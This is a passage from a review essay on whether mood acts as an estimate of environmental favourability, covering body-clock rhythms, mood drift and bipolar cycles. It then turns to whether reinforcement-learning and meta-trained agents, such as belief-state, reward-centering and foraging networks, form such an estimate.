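| **Bipolar cycles** | Patients' moods | Suggestive, and limited to some patients |

### Could a rhythm be an inherited forecast?

A defender of the estimate theory can reply that the daily rhythm is part of the estimate. *Nature's Clocks and Human Mood* argues that the available rewards differ greatly between light and dark, and that every species' body clock has evolved to match its best daily rhythm of activity. For an animal that depends on its eyes, effort is usually more rewarding by day. A running average of recent rewards that changed slowly enough to smooth out luck would still reflect the night well into the morning, but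 a clock can raise the estimate before the animal has found anything.

One reply is that natural selection supplies a prior estimate that changes with the hour, and the day's events then correct it. This is reasonable, but it changes the theory, because part of the estimate would come from the experience of the animal's ancestors. The animal's own history of rewards would no longer be enough to predict its mood.

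If the forecast idea is right, animals that feed at night should be most optimistic at night, and the clock should have the most influence when an animal has little other evidence. The larger percentage in the constant routine fits the second prediction, but it would also be larger if events simply added variation to a fixed rhythm.

Rewards should also be less surprising when the body clock leads people to expect them, so the same reward should produce a smaller prediction error in the afternoon than in the evening. *Afternoon Slump in Reward Response* (Neuroscience News, 2017) describes an experiment that tested this in healthy young men. The alternative was that the brain's response to reward would peak in the early afternoon, when people report being happiest. Offord, in *Neural Reward System Activity Varies Throughout the Day*, reports that the brain responded less to rewards in the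 afternoon than in the morning or evening. This is the expected result if the body clock forecasts rewards, though one experiment can't rule out other daily changes in the brain.

If the rhythm is a forecast, it seems to forecast the level of reward rather than its momentum. Suppose reward follows a daily wave that peaks at 2 p.m. Reward would then rise fastest at 8 a.m., so mood should be best at that time if it anticipates momentum. In Scheer and Chellappa's experiment, mood was near its worst then. That result is also hard to reconcile with a forecast of level, because by 8 a.m. it is usually light and people can find food. The low point in the small hours described in *The Mind After Midnight* fits a forecast of level much better.

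The forecast idea is less convincing for the other rhythms. Zhang, Ralph and Stinchcombe (2024) note in *A mathematical model for the role of dopamine-D2 self-regulation* that no physical cycle in the environment directly corresponds to the four-hour rhythm. In their model, the rhythm arises because dopamine limits its own level through two negative feedback loops. The activity of other animals might still be a cycle worth forecasting. Bourguignon and Storch (2017) say in *Control of Rest:Activity by a Dopaminergic Ultradian Oscillator and the Circadian Clock* that short rhythms clearly benefit the common vole and may have evolved to synchronise animals with one another. If feeding in company is safer, a vole gains most from its effort when its neighbours are active.

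A defender of the view that mood is an adaptive estimate would have to specify which kinds of effort yield less just before menstruation, and why. Unless researchers make such predictions in advance, they could describe any mood rhythm as a forecast.

### Why mood falls during dull tasks

Mood also falls steadily within a single experiment, an effect that Jangraw, Keren and colleagues (2023) call mood drift in *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks*. They first noticed it in 40 adults who had to stare at a cross on a screen. After 9.7 minutes, their average mood had fallen by 22% of the scale. The researchers found a decline in 19 groups totalling 28,482 participants. Among 886 people who rested or did a simple task online, mood fell by about 14% of the scale in 7.3 minutes.

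Mood drifted even in a gambling game in which wins and losses averaged zero and matched expectations overall. Frequent mood ratings didn't cause the drift, and it wasn't faster in people who expected a longer rest. Mood drifted more slowly in a smartphone game that people played for fun (0.9% of the scale per minute) than it did online (1.9%).

One result is strong evidence against drift being a slow internal rhythm. Jangraw and colleagues gave 450 people 7 minutes to do whatever they liked, and they most often thought, read the news or stood up. Their mood didn't fall, while it fell by 8% of the scale in a comparison group who had to rest. Something about the task must therefore cause the decline.

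Jangraw and colleagues suggest that people expect a certain rate of reward and that monotony falls short of it. Lower mood would then reflect what they lose by not doing something better, and would encourage them to switch activities. Consistent with this, people who responded more strongly to rewards also drifted more, although the relation was weak (a correlation of about 0.1). People at greater risk of depression drifted slightly less, perhaps because they expected less reward. Boredom explained very little of the decline, which is surprising if drift is a signal to do something else. But the researchers gave each person a boredom questionnaire only once or twice, so they could have missed much of it.

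This explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that mood estimates the surroundings as a whole. In Niv and colleagues' theory, a person who spends time unproductively forgoes the most reward when the surroundings are *rich*. If low mood means that better options are available, it means nearly the opposite of what it does in most of the theories discussed so far. The two interpretations also predict different behaviour. If low mood reflects missed opportunities, a person should leave the dull task quickly and start eagerly on something better, whereas if she has lowered her estimate of everything, she should be sluggish at the next task too.

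People's choices after resting give the second interpretation some support. Those who had rested gambled less often in their first four choices than those who hadn't, and people in low moods also gambled less often in Heerema and colleagues' quiz. But a long rest had no more effect than a short one, and the people whose mood had fallen most weren't the ones who gambled least. Jangraw and colleagues accept that something else about resting may have made people cautious.

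Tiredness or lack of stimulation could also be responsible. In *Resting-state memory consolidation in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, people were sleepier and felt less positive after resting than after an active period, but they felt no more negative. A single scale from unhappy to happy can't distinguish a loss of positive feeling from an increase in negative feeling.

In *Emotions and individual differences shape human foraging under threat* (Trier, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), people played a fish that could look for food, check for predators or hide. After each of 20 rounds, they rated how stressed and how excited they had felt. Both ratings fell over the game, which Trier and colleagues interpret as an effect on arousal. If the players' mood had been getting worse, stress should have risen as excitement fell. Being caught by a predator did move the two ratings in opposite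 directions. Jangraw and colleagues could test whether mood drift also reflects a change in arousal by asking people about tension as well as happiness.

### Cycles without a clock

In Eldar and colleagues' momentum theory, feedback between mood and expectations could produce the swings of bipolar disorder without any clock.

In their model, the length of such a cycle depends on how fast mood and expectations change. If both have a learning rate of 0.05, a cycle that just sustains itself lasts about 126 outcomes. If both have a learning rate of 0.5, it lasts about 12. A cycle can sustain itself only if mood strongly colours how outcomes seem, with each unit of mood making an outcome seem 1.5 to 2 units better. Carrillo and colleagues found that this effect was close to zero on average in healthy volunteers, so self-sustaining cycles should be rare, which is consistent with the rarity of bipolar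 disorder.

If a mood cycle is driven by feedback from outcomes, its timing should depend on how much happens to a person. It should slow down during a quiet fortnight in hospital, and an unusual run of luck should hasten or delay the next swing. A cycle driven by an internal clock should take the same number of days however busy the person is. Very regular cycling, as in Wehr's patients, is easier to explain with a clock, because the irregular rate of outcomes in daily life and runs of luck would disturb the timing of a feedback cycle.

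Shifting the body clock with light should also shift a mood cycle that depends on the clock, but not one produced by feedback alone. Scheer and Chellappa mention that doctors already treat some mood disorders with light, darkness or changes to when patients sleep. If these treatments work, the clock can influence such moods, but that doesn't show that it caused the illness. Both explanations may also apply to the same patient, with the clock starting a mood swing and feedback making it larger.

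### Comparing clocks, events and people

| Source of variation | Share explained | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| **Body clock** | 13% | Positive mood in everyday life |
| **Body clock** | 25% | Positive mood in a constant routine |
| **Wins and losses** | 57% to 63% | Happiness during a car-racing game |
| **Stable differences between people** | About 46% to 59% | Differences in baseline mood between people tested two weeks apart |

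These percentages can't be added or ranked, because each comes from an experiment that favoured one cause. A constant routine removes nearly all events, while a game supplies a win or a loss every few seconds and ends within an hour or two. A 24-hour wave covers at most 13% of its full range in one hour, so almost none of the body clock's effect can appear in that time. The last row, from Carrillo and colleagues' correlations between two tests of the same people, describes how people differ from one another, not how each person's mood changes.

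Drift over time seems to add little once a model accounts for events. When Jangraw and colleagues added the passage of time to a model of the smartphone game that already included rewards and expectations, its error in predicting later ratings fell by only about 3%. But over a session of dull tasks, drift can easily be larger than the effects an experimenter is looking for, so Carrillo and colleagues included a steady change over time in all their models. They found that recent results and people's earlier ratings together predicted about 87% of the variation in mood. Earlier ratings also reflect the body clock, tiredness and a person's usual mood, so this doesn't show that events explain 87% of the variation.

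Of these figures, only the 13% comes from a setting where both the body clock and ordinary events could affect mood. Events could account for much of the rest, although differences in sleep and careless ratings must account for some of it. A daily rhythm also largely averages out over a whole day, so it can't explain why someone is gloomier this week than last. Slower rhythms could help explain moods that last days or weeks, but for most of these rhythms, researchers have not yet separated the effects of the body's schedule from those of events.

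## Would an artificial agent need such an estimate?

Human and animal moods depend on body clocks and hormones as well as experience. A designer can build an artificial agent without body clocks or hormones, which makes it easier to ask whether an agent in changing surroundings would need to estimate how favourable they are.

Suppose a robot decides at each step whether to search a room for scrap. A search gains 1 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones, and the two are equally common. After each step the robot finds out whether conditions were good or bad, and they stay the same for the next step with probability 0.9. A robot that ignores the past gains nothing on average, whether it always searches, never searches or tosses a coin. One that searches only after a good step gains an average of 0.8 per search, or 0.4 per step, since it searches on half the steps.

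The next room looks the same to the robot whether its last step was good or bad, so a rule based only on what it can see now must treat the two cases alike. If a hidden condition persists and changes which action is best, the best policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) must also depend on what happened earlier.

This argument supports giving the robot memory, but only sometimes supports giving it anything like mood. If conditions stayed the same with probability 0.1, the robot could still gain 0.4 per step, but only by searching after *bad* steps. A robot that became more likely to search after success would lose 0.4 per step.

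### How much must the agent remember?

Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment is in a hidden state s. When the agent takes action a, the state changes to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent then receives an observation o, which may include a reward, with probability O(o | s′, a). If b(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s, its new belief state is

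b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N,

where the sum runs over all states s, and N makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief state is a sufficient summary of history, so an agent that has it would gain nothing by remembering more. The average reward for an action and the probability of each observation depend on the past only through b, and the formula computes the next belief state from b, the action and the observation. Any plan therefore has the same expected reward after two histories that lead to the same belief state, so the same plan is best after both. This requires the agent to know the probabilities T and O, or to treat any unknown ones as part of the hidden state.

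In *Trust your gut*, the belief state of the simulated bird that learns by Bayes' rule is a single number, the probability that food is plentiful. A step of foraging at full effort has a 70% chance of finding food in good conditions and a 30% chance in bad ones. Starting from 0.5, an unsuccessful step lowers the probability to 0.30. Foraging at half effort halves the chances of finding food, so an unsuccessful step lowers the probability only to 0.43. The bird therefore has to account for how hard it tried to interpret its failures correctly.

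### What the argument does not show

One number is enough for this bird because its surroundings can be in only two states. If food and danger vary independently, an agent needs to track both. A rich, dangerous place and a poor, safe one might be equally favourable overall, but an agent should stay close to cover in the first and range widely in the second. An agent that stored only overall favourability couldn't tell which to do.

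The summary needn't change slowly either. The robot that searches for scrap should revise its summary completely after every change in conditions, because it always learns what the conditions were. Different tasks also don't have to share a summary if their conditions are unrelated.

The agent may not have a separate estimate for a researcher to find. *Trust your gut* mentions bees that seem to follow a "two-strikes" rule when they decide whether to leave a patch. An agent that leaves after two failures in a row needs to remember only whether its last attempt failed. That memory is part of the rule for leaving, and the agent may not use it for any other decision. Caddis fly larvae seem to use even less information, staying in each patch for a constant time whatever the conditions. The belief state is enough for the best possible behaviour, but an agent can often do well with much less information.

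### When an agent can do without it

An agent doesn't need to estimate conditions it can see, though it may still need to know how long they will last, as in the 2013 model of contrast effects. In *Trust your gut*, birds that could see whether food was plentiful survived best when conditions changed at the rate they were adapted to. When conditions changed much faster or slower, these birds often did worse than birds that had to judge conditions from the food they found or their fat reserves.

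Estimating conditions is also useless if they don't persist, or if the best action is the same in all of them. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes a robot that earns a reward for touching a certain object. In "virtual drift", someone adds a different object that the robot shouldn't touch. The robot has something new to learn, but the right response to the first object stays the same. In "real drift", touching the first object starts to bring punishment. Only real drift changes the best response to the same observation, so only real drift gives the robot a reason to track which condition it is in.

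In the simulations in *Trust your gut*, tracking conditions also brings little benefit when good and bad conditions are nearly alike, when they alternate very quickly, or when one is far more common. In the last case, the agent can simply behave as though the common condition were permanent.

### Fat, batteries and other substitutes

Even when past conditions matter, another part of an agent's state may already reflect them, as fat does for the birds in *Trust your gut*. In the standard setting, where good and bad periods each lasted 100 hours on average, birds that relied on their fat and Bayesian learners differed by only 0.04% in their chances of surviving the winter. The difference was below 1% in most other settings.

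Fat works well as a record of conditions because distinguishing good periods from bad ones is most useful when they last a long time, and long periods also give fat time to rise or fall. Bayesian learning had a clear advantage only when periods lasted about 20 hours and the food supply differed greatly between them. At that length, conditions changed too quickly for fat to keep up but slowly enough for learning to help.

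A solar-powered robot could use its battery in the same way. A low charge would suggest that the weather had recently been dull, so the robot could respond to the weather without storing a separate record of it. But a robot that recharges from the mains learns nothing about its surroundings from a full battery. The comparison in *Trust your gut* also involves only uncertainty about food, and fat would be a poor record of how many predators a bird had met. The paper suggests that moods might be better records than fat, because an animal doesn't need them as fuel and evolution could shape them more freely to carry information.

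An agent can also adapt through the way it learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes* (Chalmers and Luczak, 2022) modifies Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The modified method multiplies each correction to an estimate by the probability that the agent would choose that action. If an agent chose one action 90% of the time, its estimate for that action would therefore fall quickly when the rewards stopped, but one lucky result from an action it chose 5% of the time would hardly change that action's estimate.

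They tested both methods, each at its best learning rate, on seven slot machines whose odds changed places every 100 steps, so that the best machine became the worst. Ordinary Q-learning was ahead at first, but the new rule soon overtook it. With many machines, the new rule did worse because the agent was too slow to settle on a new favourite. The changes only moved the same odds between machines, so although the agent had to adapt, an accurate estimate of overall favourability would have stayed the same throughout.

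### An agent designed to get depressed

Designers have often given agents something like emotion anyway. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers on agents that learn from reward. They explain that these agents need not learn their emotions. Designers attach the emotions to quantities the agent already uses, such as its estimates of value.

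An earlier example comes from Webster (1992), in *Why Intelligent Systems Should Get Depressed Occasionally and Appropriately*. His program, DEPlanner, plans how to stack blocks. It gains 5 points for a success and loses 5 for a failure, and it saves its plans for reuse. From time to time the rules about which blocks can go where change without warning, so old plans start to fail. If DEPlanner finds a change of rule that would explain its recent failures, it works out whether to stop and think:

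benefit = (extra points per minute from new plans × minutes they will stay useful) − (points per minute from current plans × minutes needed to replan).

If the result is positive, DEPlanner becomes "depressed". It stops working and makes new plans for old problems that its saved plans would now fail to solve. Suppose its current plans earn 3 points a minute, new plans would add 2 points a minute, and replanning takes 20 minutes, during which it would lose 60 points. If the new rules will last 100 minutes, the benefit is 200 − 60 = 140, so DEPlanner should stop and replan. If they will last only 25 minutes, the benefit is 50 − 60 = −10, so it should keep using its current plans despite its failures.

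Webster compared DEPlanner with a version that couldn't become depressed. The normal version scored 5,010 points, 18% more than the other version's 4,250. During the depression, the normal version's "self-esteem", the share of remembered goals that it could still achieve, fell from 1 to 0.53 and then recovered to 0.93.

The comparison shows that replanning was worthwhile after a lasting change, but not that the program needed a mood. Webster didn't test a program that replanned after every few failures without calculating the benefit. He reports a single pair of scores and left for later the question of how they depend on the program's settings. DEPlanner's depression also begins with an explanation of particular failures, so it isn't a running estimate of how favourable the surroundings are. The closest thing to such an estimate is the number of points per minute that current plans earn.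 As in the theory of Niv and colleagues, a higher rate makes time more valuable, which gives DEPlanner a reason to keep working.

### Subtracting the average reward

Some learning methods keep a running average of reward. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method for tasks that continue indefinitely. The agent subtracts the average from each new reward before learning from it.

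This helps because such agents usually multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step they have to wait for it. If the average reward per step is r, the value of every state then includes the same large amount, r/(1 − γ). Naik and colleagues give the example of three states that repeat in a cycle, with a reward of 3 for leaving the first. The average reward is 1, and with γ = 0.99 the three values are about 101, 99 and 100. An agent that learns these values separately can easily make errors larger than the differences between them. After centering, the values are about 1, −1 and 0.

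Naik and colleagues compared Q-learning with and without centering. In one task, the agent decided which jobs to accept when it had a limited number of servers. Q-learning with centering did at least as well as ordinary Q-learning at every discount factor γ, and it still worked well when γ was close to 1, where ordinary Q-learning got worse. Adding the same amount to every reward greatly affected how the ordinary agent learned, but made little difference with centering.

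*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested centering with four common learning algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks. It measured how much centering increased each algorithm's advantage over random behaviour, using the best settings found for each version. One swimming task dominates some of the averages, so the last column leaves it out.

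| Algorithm | Average improvement | Without the swimming task |
|---|---|---|
| **DDPG** | 51% | 28% |
| **TD3** | 22% | 17% |
| **SAC** | 158% | 7% |
| **PPO** | 9% | 7% |

Centering therefore usually helps, though often by much less than the headline averages suggest. Wan and colleagues updated their estimate of the average reward using the agent's prediction errors, which worked better than a simple moving average of rewards. But *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) cites evidence that the simple moving average can do just as well, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) reports that the prediction-error method can become unstable in deep learning.

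This average is a single number that the agent builds from experience and uses in everything it learns, but it doesn't serve the main function of a mood. In a continuing task, adding 8 to every reward makes the surroundings more rewarding without changing which action is best. Subtracting the average removes an amount that all the options share, which helps the agent learn their relative values but doesn't make it bolder or more cautious in bad times. If someone suddenly raised the stored average, the results of any action would at first be worse than expected and the agent might switch actions, but the effect should fade as its other estimates adjusted.

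Naik and colleagues warn against centering rewards in tasks that end. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If it subtracts its average reward of −1, every step scores 0, and it no longer has any reason to reach the goal quickly.

### When the average does change decisions

The average reward matters more directly when actions take different amounts of time, as in Charnov's rule for leaving a patch. Suppose a robot can do a job worth 10 points in 8 minutes or one worth 4 points in 2 minutes. If it earns 0.5 points a minute on average, the long job is worth 10 − 4 = 6 after subtracting what the robot would usually earn in that time, and the short one is worth 4 − 1 = 3. If the average is 1.5 points a minute, the long job is worth 10 − 12 = −2 and the short one 4 − 3 = 1. The higher average makes the short job the better choice, and it would make every other slow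 job less attractive too.

The average reward rate comes closest to a favourability estimate among the quantities that engineers build into agents. But many methods estimate a single long-run average, whereas an estimate like mood has to follow conditions as they change. In *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) point out that existing methods, which divide rewards by durations, can give the wrong rate when both change over time. They propose a different kind of average that they say remains correct, and report that it performs well against existing algorithms.

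### Letting a mood evolve

In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) used simulated evolution to shape what affected an agent's mood and how mood affected its behaviour. Each simulation began with 100 agents that ate from a shared supply, which grew back at a varying rate. Each agent had a mood variable that rose or fell with signals such as hunger, recent energy gains and seeing others punished, and then faded. Mood changed how much the agent tried to eat. The strength and direction of all these effects were random at first and evolved as agents with plenty of energy reproduced and those with none died.

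Anagnou and colleagues ran two conditions 1,000 times each. In one, agents only competed for food. In the other, they could also punish agents that ate more than they would tolerate, which took energy from both the punisher and the punished. Agents that only competed evolved to eat more when hungry, and their populations grew and then collapsed as food ran out. When punishment was possible, agents evolved to eat more when they had been gaining energy and less when they had been losing it, since a loss could mean that others were punishing them. Some of these populations avoided collapse, but they stayed very small because punishment used so much energy.

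The contrast between competing and punished agents is less clear than the reversal Anagnou and colleagues describe, in which a bad mood makes competing agents eat more and punished agents eat less. Among the competing agents, "bad mood" means hunger. When the researchers later tested the effects of mood, they defined it as rising with energy gains. By that definition, the competing agents also tended to eat more in a good mood, though the link was weak.

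That later test is the best evidence that the mood variable affected behaviour. The researchers artificially raised the mood of agents that had evolved under punishment, and on average the agents ate more and punished more, though some populations did the opposite. Mood therefore influenced both eating and punishing, but the designers had built it to do so, and it was the only way an agent's recent experience could affect either behaviour.

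The main comparison was between two social environments, and both groups of agents had moods, so the comparison doesn't show that having a mood improved survival. Anagnou and colleagues note that the evolved links were rarely close to zero, which suggests that responding to these signals was useful. To test whether combining the signals into one mood variable was also useful, they could let a second group evolve a separate link from each signal to each behaviour. It would be evidence for combining them if the agents with a mood survived better, or adapted sooner when the food supply changed.

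## Do agents trained across many environments form such an estimate?

Anagnou and colleagues built a mood variable into every agent and let its effects evolve, so their simulation couldn't show whether a mood would arise in agents that started without one. Meta-reinforcement learning is a better test because designers give the agent a memory without specifying what it should remember.

### Learning after the weights are fixed

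The agent is usually a recurrent neural network, which can store information in its weights and in the activity of its units. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and they change only during training. The activity changes at every step and feeds into the next step, so it can carry information forward.

In training, a program picks a task at random from a family of tasks, such as pairs of slot machines with unknown odds, and resets the network's activity. At each step the network receives its last action and the reward that followed, then chooses again. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. After thousands of tasks, the designers fix the weights and test the network on new tasks. If it still improves within each task, it must be learning through its activity, because its weights can no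 longer change. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the changes in the weights as slow learning and the changes in activity as fast adaptation.

Two groups published this method in November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained networks on sets of 5, 10 or 50 slot machines. With 10 machines and 100 plays, their network won 83.5 times on average, compared with 49.9 for random play and 82.8 for an approximation to the best possible strategy. With 50 machines and 500 plays, the network won 439 times and the approximation won 464. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the approximation, it matched the approximation's results, so the network was capable of playing better than it had learned to from reward.

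Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, confirmed that the networks depended on their record of rewards, since they did no better than chance without it. Their networks also learned how the machines in a family were related. In some families, the two machines' chances of giving a reward always added up to 1, so a loss on one was evidence that the other was more likely to give a reward. Networks trained on such pairs did better on them than networks trained on unrelated machines, but worse on unrelated machines.

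In another experiment, the odds changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the type of episode could be inferred only from the network's own results. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to the network's choices and found a higher learning rate in the volatile episodes, as Behrens and colleagues had found in people. In a 2018 follow-up, several of the same researchers found that the activity of some units in a network of this kind tracked volatility. When they lowered the activity of the two units that tracked it most closely, the network learned more slowly.

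Nobody designed those units to track volatility, so they are good evidence that training can produce an internal estimate of general conditions that controls behaviour. But volatility is different from favourability, since fast-changing surroundings can be rich or poor.

### Two worlds

Suppose a rich world and a poor world differ only in how favourable they are. They are equally common, and each lasts for a whole run of choices. In the rich world, each option has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.5 of giving a reward of 1. In the poor world, the probability is either 0.5 or 0.1. A separate coin toss for each option decides which of the two probabilities applies.

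On average, an option fails 30% of the time in the rich world and 70% of the time in the poor one. If the agent tries option A once and it fails, the probability of the rich world drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent has never tried option B, but B's expected payoff should fall from 0.5 to

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

An agent that tracks each option separately would lower its estimate of A and leave its estimate of B at 0.5. A's failure is evidence about B only because the two options are in the same world, so a lower estimate of B suggests that the agent is taking the world into account.

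The table shows what an ideal learner should expect after one failure on A in this example and in two families of slot machines that researchers have used.

| Family of tasks | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated machines, with any odds equally likely** | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **Machines whose chances add up to 1** | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **Two worlds** | 0.34 | 0.42 |

Training a network on machines with unrelated chances of reward gives it no reason to connect them. A network trained on pairs whose chances add up to 1 does learn a connection, but a failure on machine A raises its estimate of machine B. The two chances in such a pair always average 0.5, so every pair is equally favourable and there are no differences for a mood to track.

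Even in the two-world family, training might not produce a favourability estimate. After A fails, both kinds of agent prefer B to A. Their choices differ if A is then withdrawn and the agent must make one last choice between B and a certain 0.45. The agent that takes the world into account accepts the 0.45, while the agent that tracks options separately tries B. After a single try of A, taking the world into account raises the average payoff from that last choice only from 0.50 to 0.515. If the agent had already tried enough options to be sure which world it was in, the average would be 0.575. The training tasks would therefore have to include choices like this, preferably after the agent has seen plenty of evidence.

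*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that a network trained in this way approximates the best possible policy if it is flexible enough and training finds the best weights. A perfectly trained network would therefore accept the certain payment after A failed. But training often falls short. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, where the network had to learn which of two new pictures brought a reward, only 43% of training runs with the best settings reached top performance.

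### Four tests

A network could also make the right choice by learning a specific rule, such as taking the certain payment after losing on A. Four tests would help distinguish a favourability estimate from a collection of such rules.

If an agent forms such an estimate, a researcher should be able to predict from its activity alone whether the world is rich or poor. Passing this test is not enough to show that the agent forms one, because an agent that tracked ten options separately would also pass. The researcher could work out the kind of world from the ten records even if the agent never combined them.

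The quantity should also persist when the situation changes. The usual training method prevents it from persisting between tasks, because it resets the network's activity whenever a new task begins. Duan and colleagues let activity carry over between repeated runs through the same maze, but reset it before the next maze. For a network to have a chance to develop a mood, designers would have to put several different situations into one long task and make conditions good or bad across all of them.

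The quantity should affect choices unrelated to the rewards that produced it, just as A's failure should affect the agent's willingness to try B. Finally, altering the quantity should change those choices. If a researcher shifts the agent's activity towards the pattern it shows in a poor world and the agent doesn't become more reluctant to try new options, it probably wasn't using that part of its activity to judge them.

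### What the activity contains

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with ideal Bayesian agents on ten prediction tasks and four tasks that involved choosing between two slot machines. The networks and the Bayesian agents behaved almost identically. The researchers then tested whether they also worked in the same way, by training further networks to translate each agent's internal state into the other's and checking whether the translated state led to the same outputs.

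The trained networks' states translated well into Bayesian ones. But when Mikulik and colleagues put translated Bayesian states into the trained networks, the outputs weren't always right. They suspect that the networks store more than they need. A Bayesian agent predicting coin tosses is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the totals matter, but a trained network may have a different pattern of activity for each order.

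In the slot machine tasks, the researchers could often translate the activity of untrained networks into Bayesian states about as well as that of trained ones. A large network with random weights gives almost every history its own pattern of activity, so a good decoder can recover the history and compute the Bayesian state from it. A claim that training produced a favourability estimate therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network. These results also don't bear directly on favourability, because the two machines' odds were independent, so a loss on one shouldn't change the ideal agent's estimate of the other. If each machine either pays or doesn't, that agent needs only a count of wins and losses on each.

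Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, tried to make the internal states more compact. They trained one part of the agent to predict its next observation and reward, and gave the part that chose actions only a short summary from the predicting part. Across a wide variety of tasks, these summaries were closer to the ideal belief state than the activity of ordinary networks was, even when both kinds of agent acted optimally.

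The predictive agent also did better when it had to give up some reward to get information. In one task, ten machines gave rewards of 1 or 5, and an eleventh gave little reward but revealed which of the ten gave 5. Only the agent trained to predict learned the best strategy. Wang and colleagues' network had solved a similar problem, but they had presented rewards in a format that made the clue easier to use. An agent that can't learn to give up reward for information may also be slow to find out that conditions have improved, like the agents that rested through good conditions.

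Predicting rewards might help an agent form a favourability estimate. In the two-world family, an agent has to judge which kind of world it is in to predict the reward from an option it has never tried, even if that judgement doesn't affect its next choice. Kuo and colleagues didn't test this, because the two slot machines in their changing task changed independently.

### A network that separates good spells from bad

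*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment to a test of favourability. Its networks learned only to predict future reward from a stream of smells and rewards modelled on experiments with mice, and didn't choose actions. In two tasks, the hidden condition was whether a reward was still on its way. A simple decoder recovered 61% and 67% of the variation in the ideal beliefs from the trained networks' activity, compared with 38% and 41% before training.

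In a third task, trials came in blocks of five. The rewards in a block were either all small or all ten times as large, and only the rewards showed which kind of block it was. After training, the network's activity between trials settled into one pattern in small-reward blocks and a different one in large-reward blocks. The two patterns stayed distinct for waits as long as those in the training data. After much longer waits, the activity returned to a single resting pattern.

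Like a mood, this state outlasts the reward that caused it, changes the network's response to the next smell, and eventually fades. But there was only one smell, so the network may have learned that smell's current value rather than how good its surroundings were in general. A second smell could settle this, if both smells brought large rewards in good blocks and small ones in bad blocks. A network that estimates how good its surroundings are should then raise its prediction for one smell after a large reward for the other. Hennig and colleagues also trained each network on a single task, so their results aren't evidence about training across many environments.

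Their results also show that a network can predict reward well without much of an internal model. In one of the earlier tasks, networks with only two units learned to predict reward even though their activity poorly represented the task's 25 hidden states.

### Foraging agents

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents in a simulated world with two patches of food. A patch yielded less the longer an agent stayed, and recovered as soon as the agent entered the other one. The distance between the patches varied from 5 to 12 metres. As Charnov's theorem predicts, the agents stayed longer when the patches were further apart, by about 10 steps for each extra metre.

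The agents stayed about 16 steps too long on average, and mice and people tend to stay too long as well. The agents discounted later rewards, which gave them a reason to delay travelling. After Wispinski and colleagues accounted for this discounting, the average difference from the best leaving time was only about one step.

They then looked inside one agent and found a unit whose activity rose during each visit. When the patches were farther apart, it rose higher before the agent left. This looks like a threshold for leaving that depends on how rich the surroundings are, although nobody altered the unit's activity to see whether the agent would leave earlier or later. The agent's sensors also covered every direction and reported the distance to each object, so it could have set the threshold from what it saw without estimating anything from past rewards. Hiding the distance, or varying how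 much food unseen patches contained, would give the agent a reason to form an estimate.

The table shows how far each study goes towards meeting the four tests. Duan and colleagues measured only how much reward their agents earned, so their results meet none of the tests.

| Study | Quantity | Can researchers decode it? | Does it persist in a new situation? | Does it affect unrelated choices? | Does altering it change behaviour? |
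|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wang and colleagues, with the 2018 follow-up** | Volatility | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, learning slowed |
| **Mikulik and colleagues** | Evidence about each option | Yes, but often before training too | Not tested | Not tested | Partly, as they replaced the whole state |
| **Kuo and colleagues** | Beliefs about hidden conditions | Yes, best in agents trained to predict | Not tested | Not tested | Partly, as they replaced the whole state |
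| **Hennig and colleagues** | Size of current rewards | Yes, better than before training | Only across trials with the same smell | The network made no choices | Not tested |
| **Wispinski and colleagues** | Distance between patches | Partly, as one unit varied with it | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

None of these studies tested whether success or failure in one situation changed an agent's decisions in an unrelated one, which is the most important test for a theory of mood. The training tasks also gave the agents little or no reason to behave this way.

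### Agents that look back instead of keeping a tally

Recurrent networks have to compress the past into their current activity. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can keep a separate record of each past step and retrieve it later.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer on planning tasks inspired by experiments with rodents. The transformer stored partly finished calculations in its memory of earlier steps and retrieved them when it had to decide. It didn't seem to use either of the standard strategies, learning the value of each action directly or planning ahead with a model of the environment.

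A transformer could store the outcome of each attempt and work out how favourable its environment is only when a choice depends on it. It might then have no running estimate to find. Failures on A would still make it less likely to try B, so its behaviour would look like the effect of a mood. But a researcher who wanted to alter its estimate might have to change many stored records or intervene in the calculation as the choice is made.

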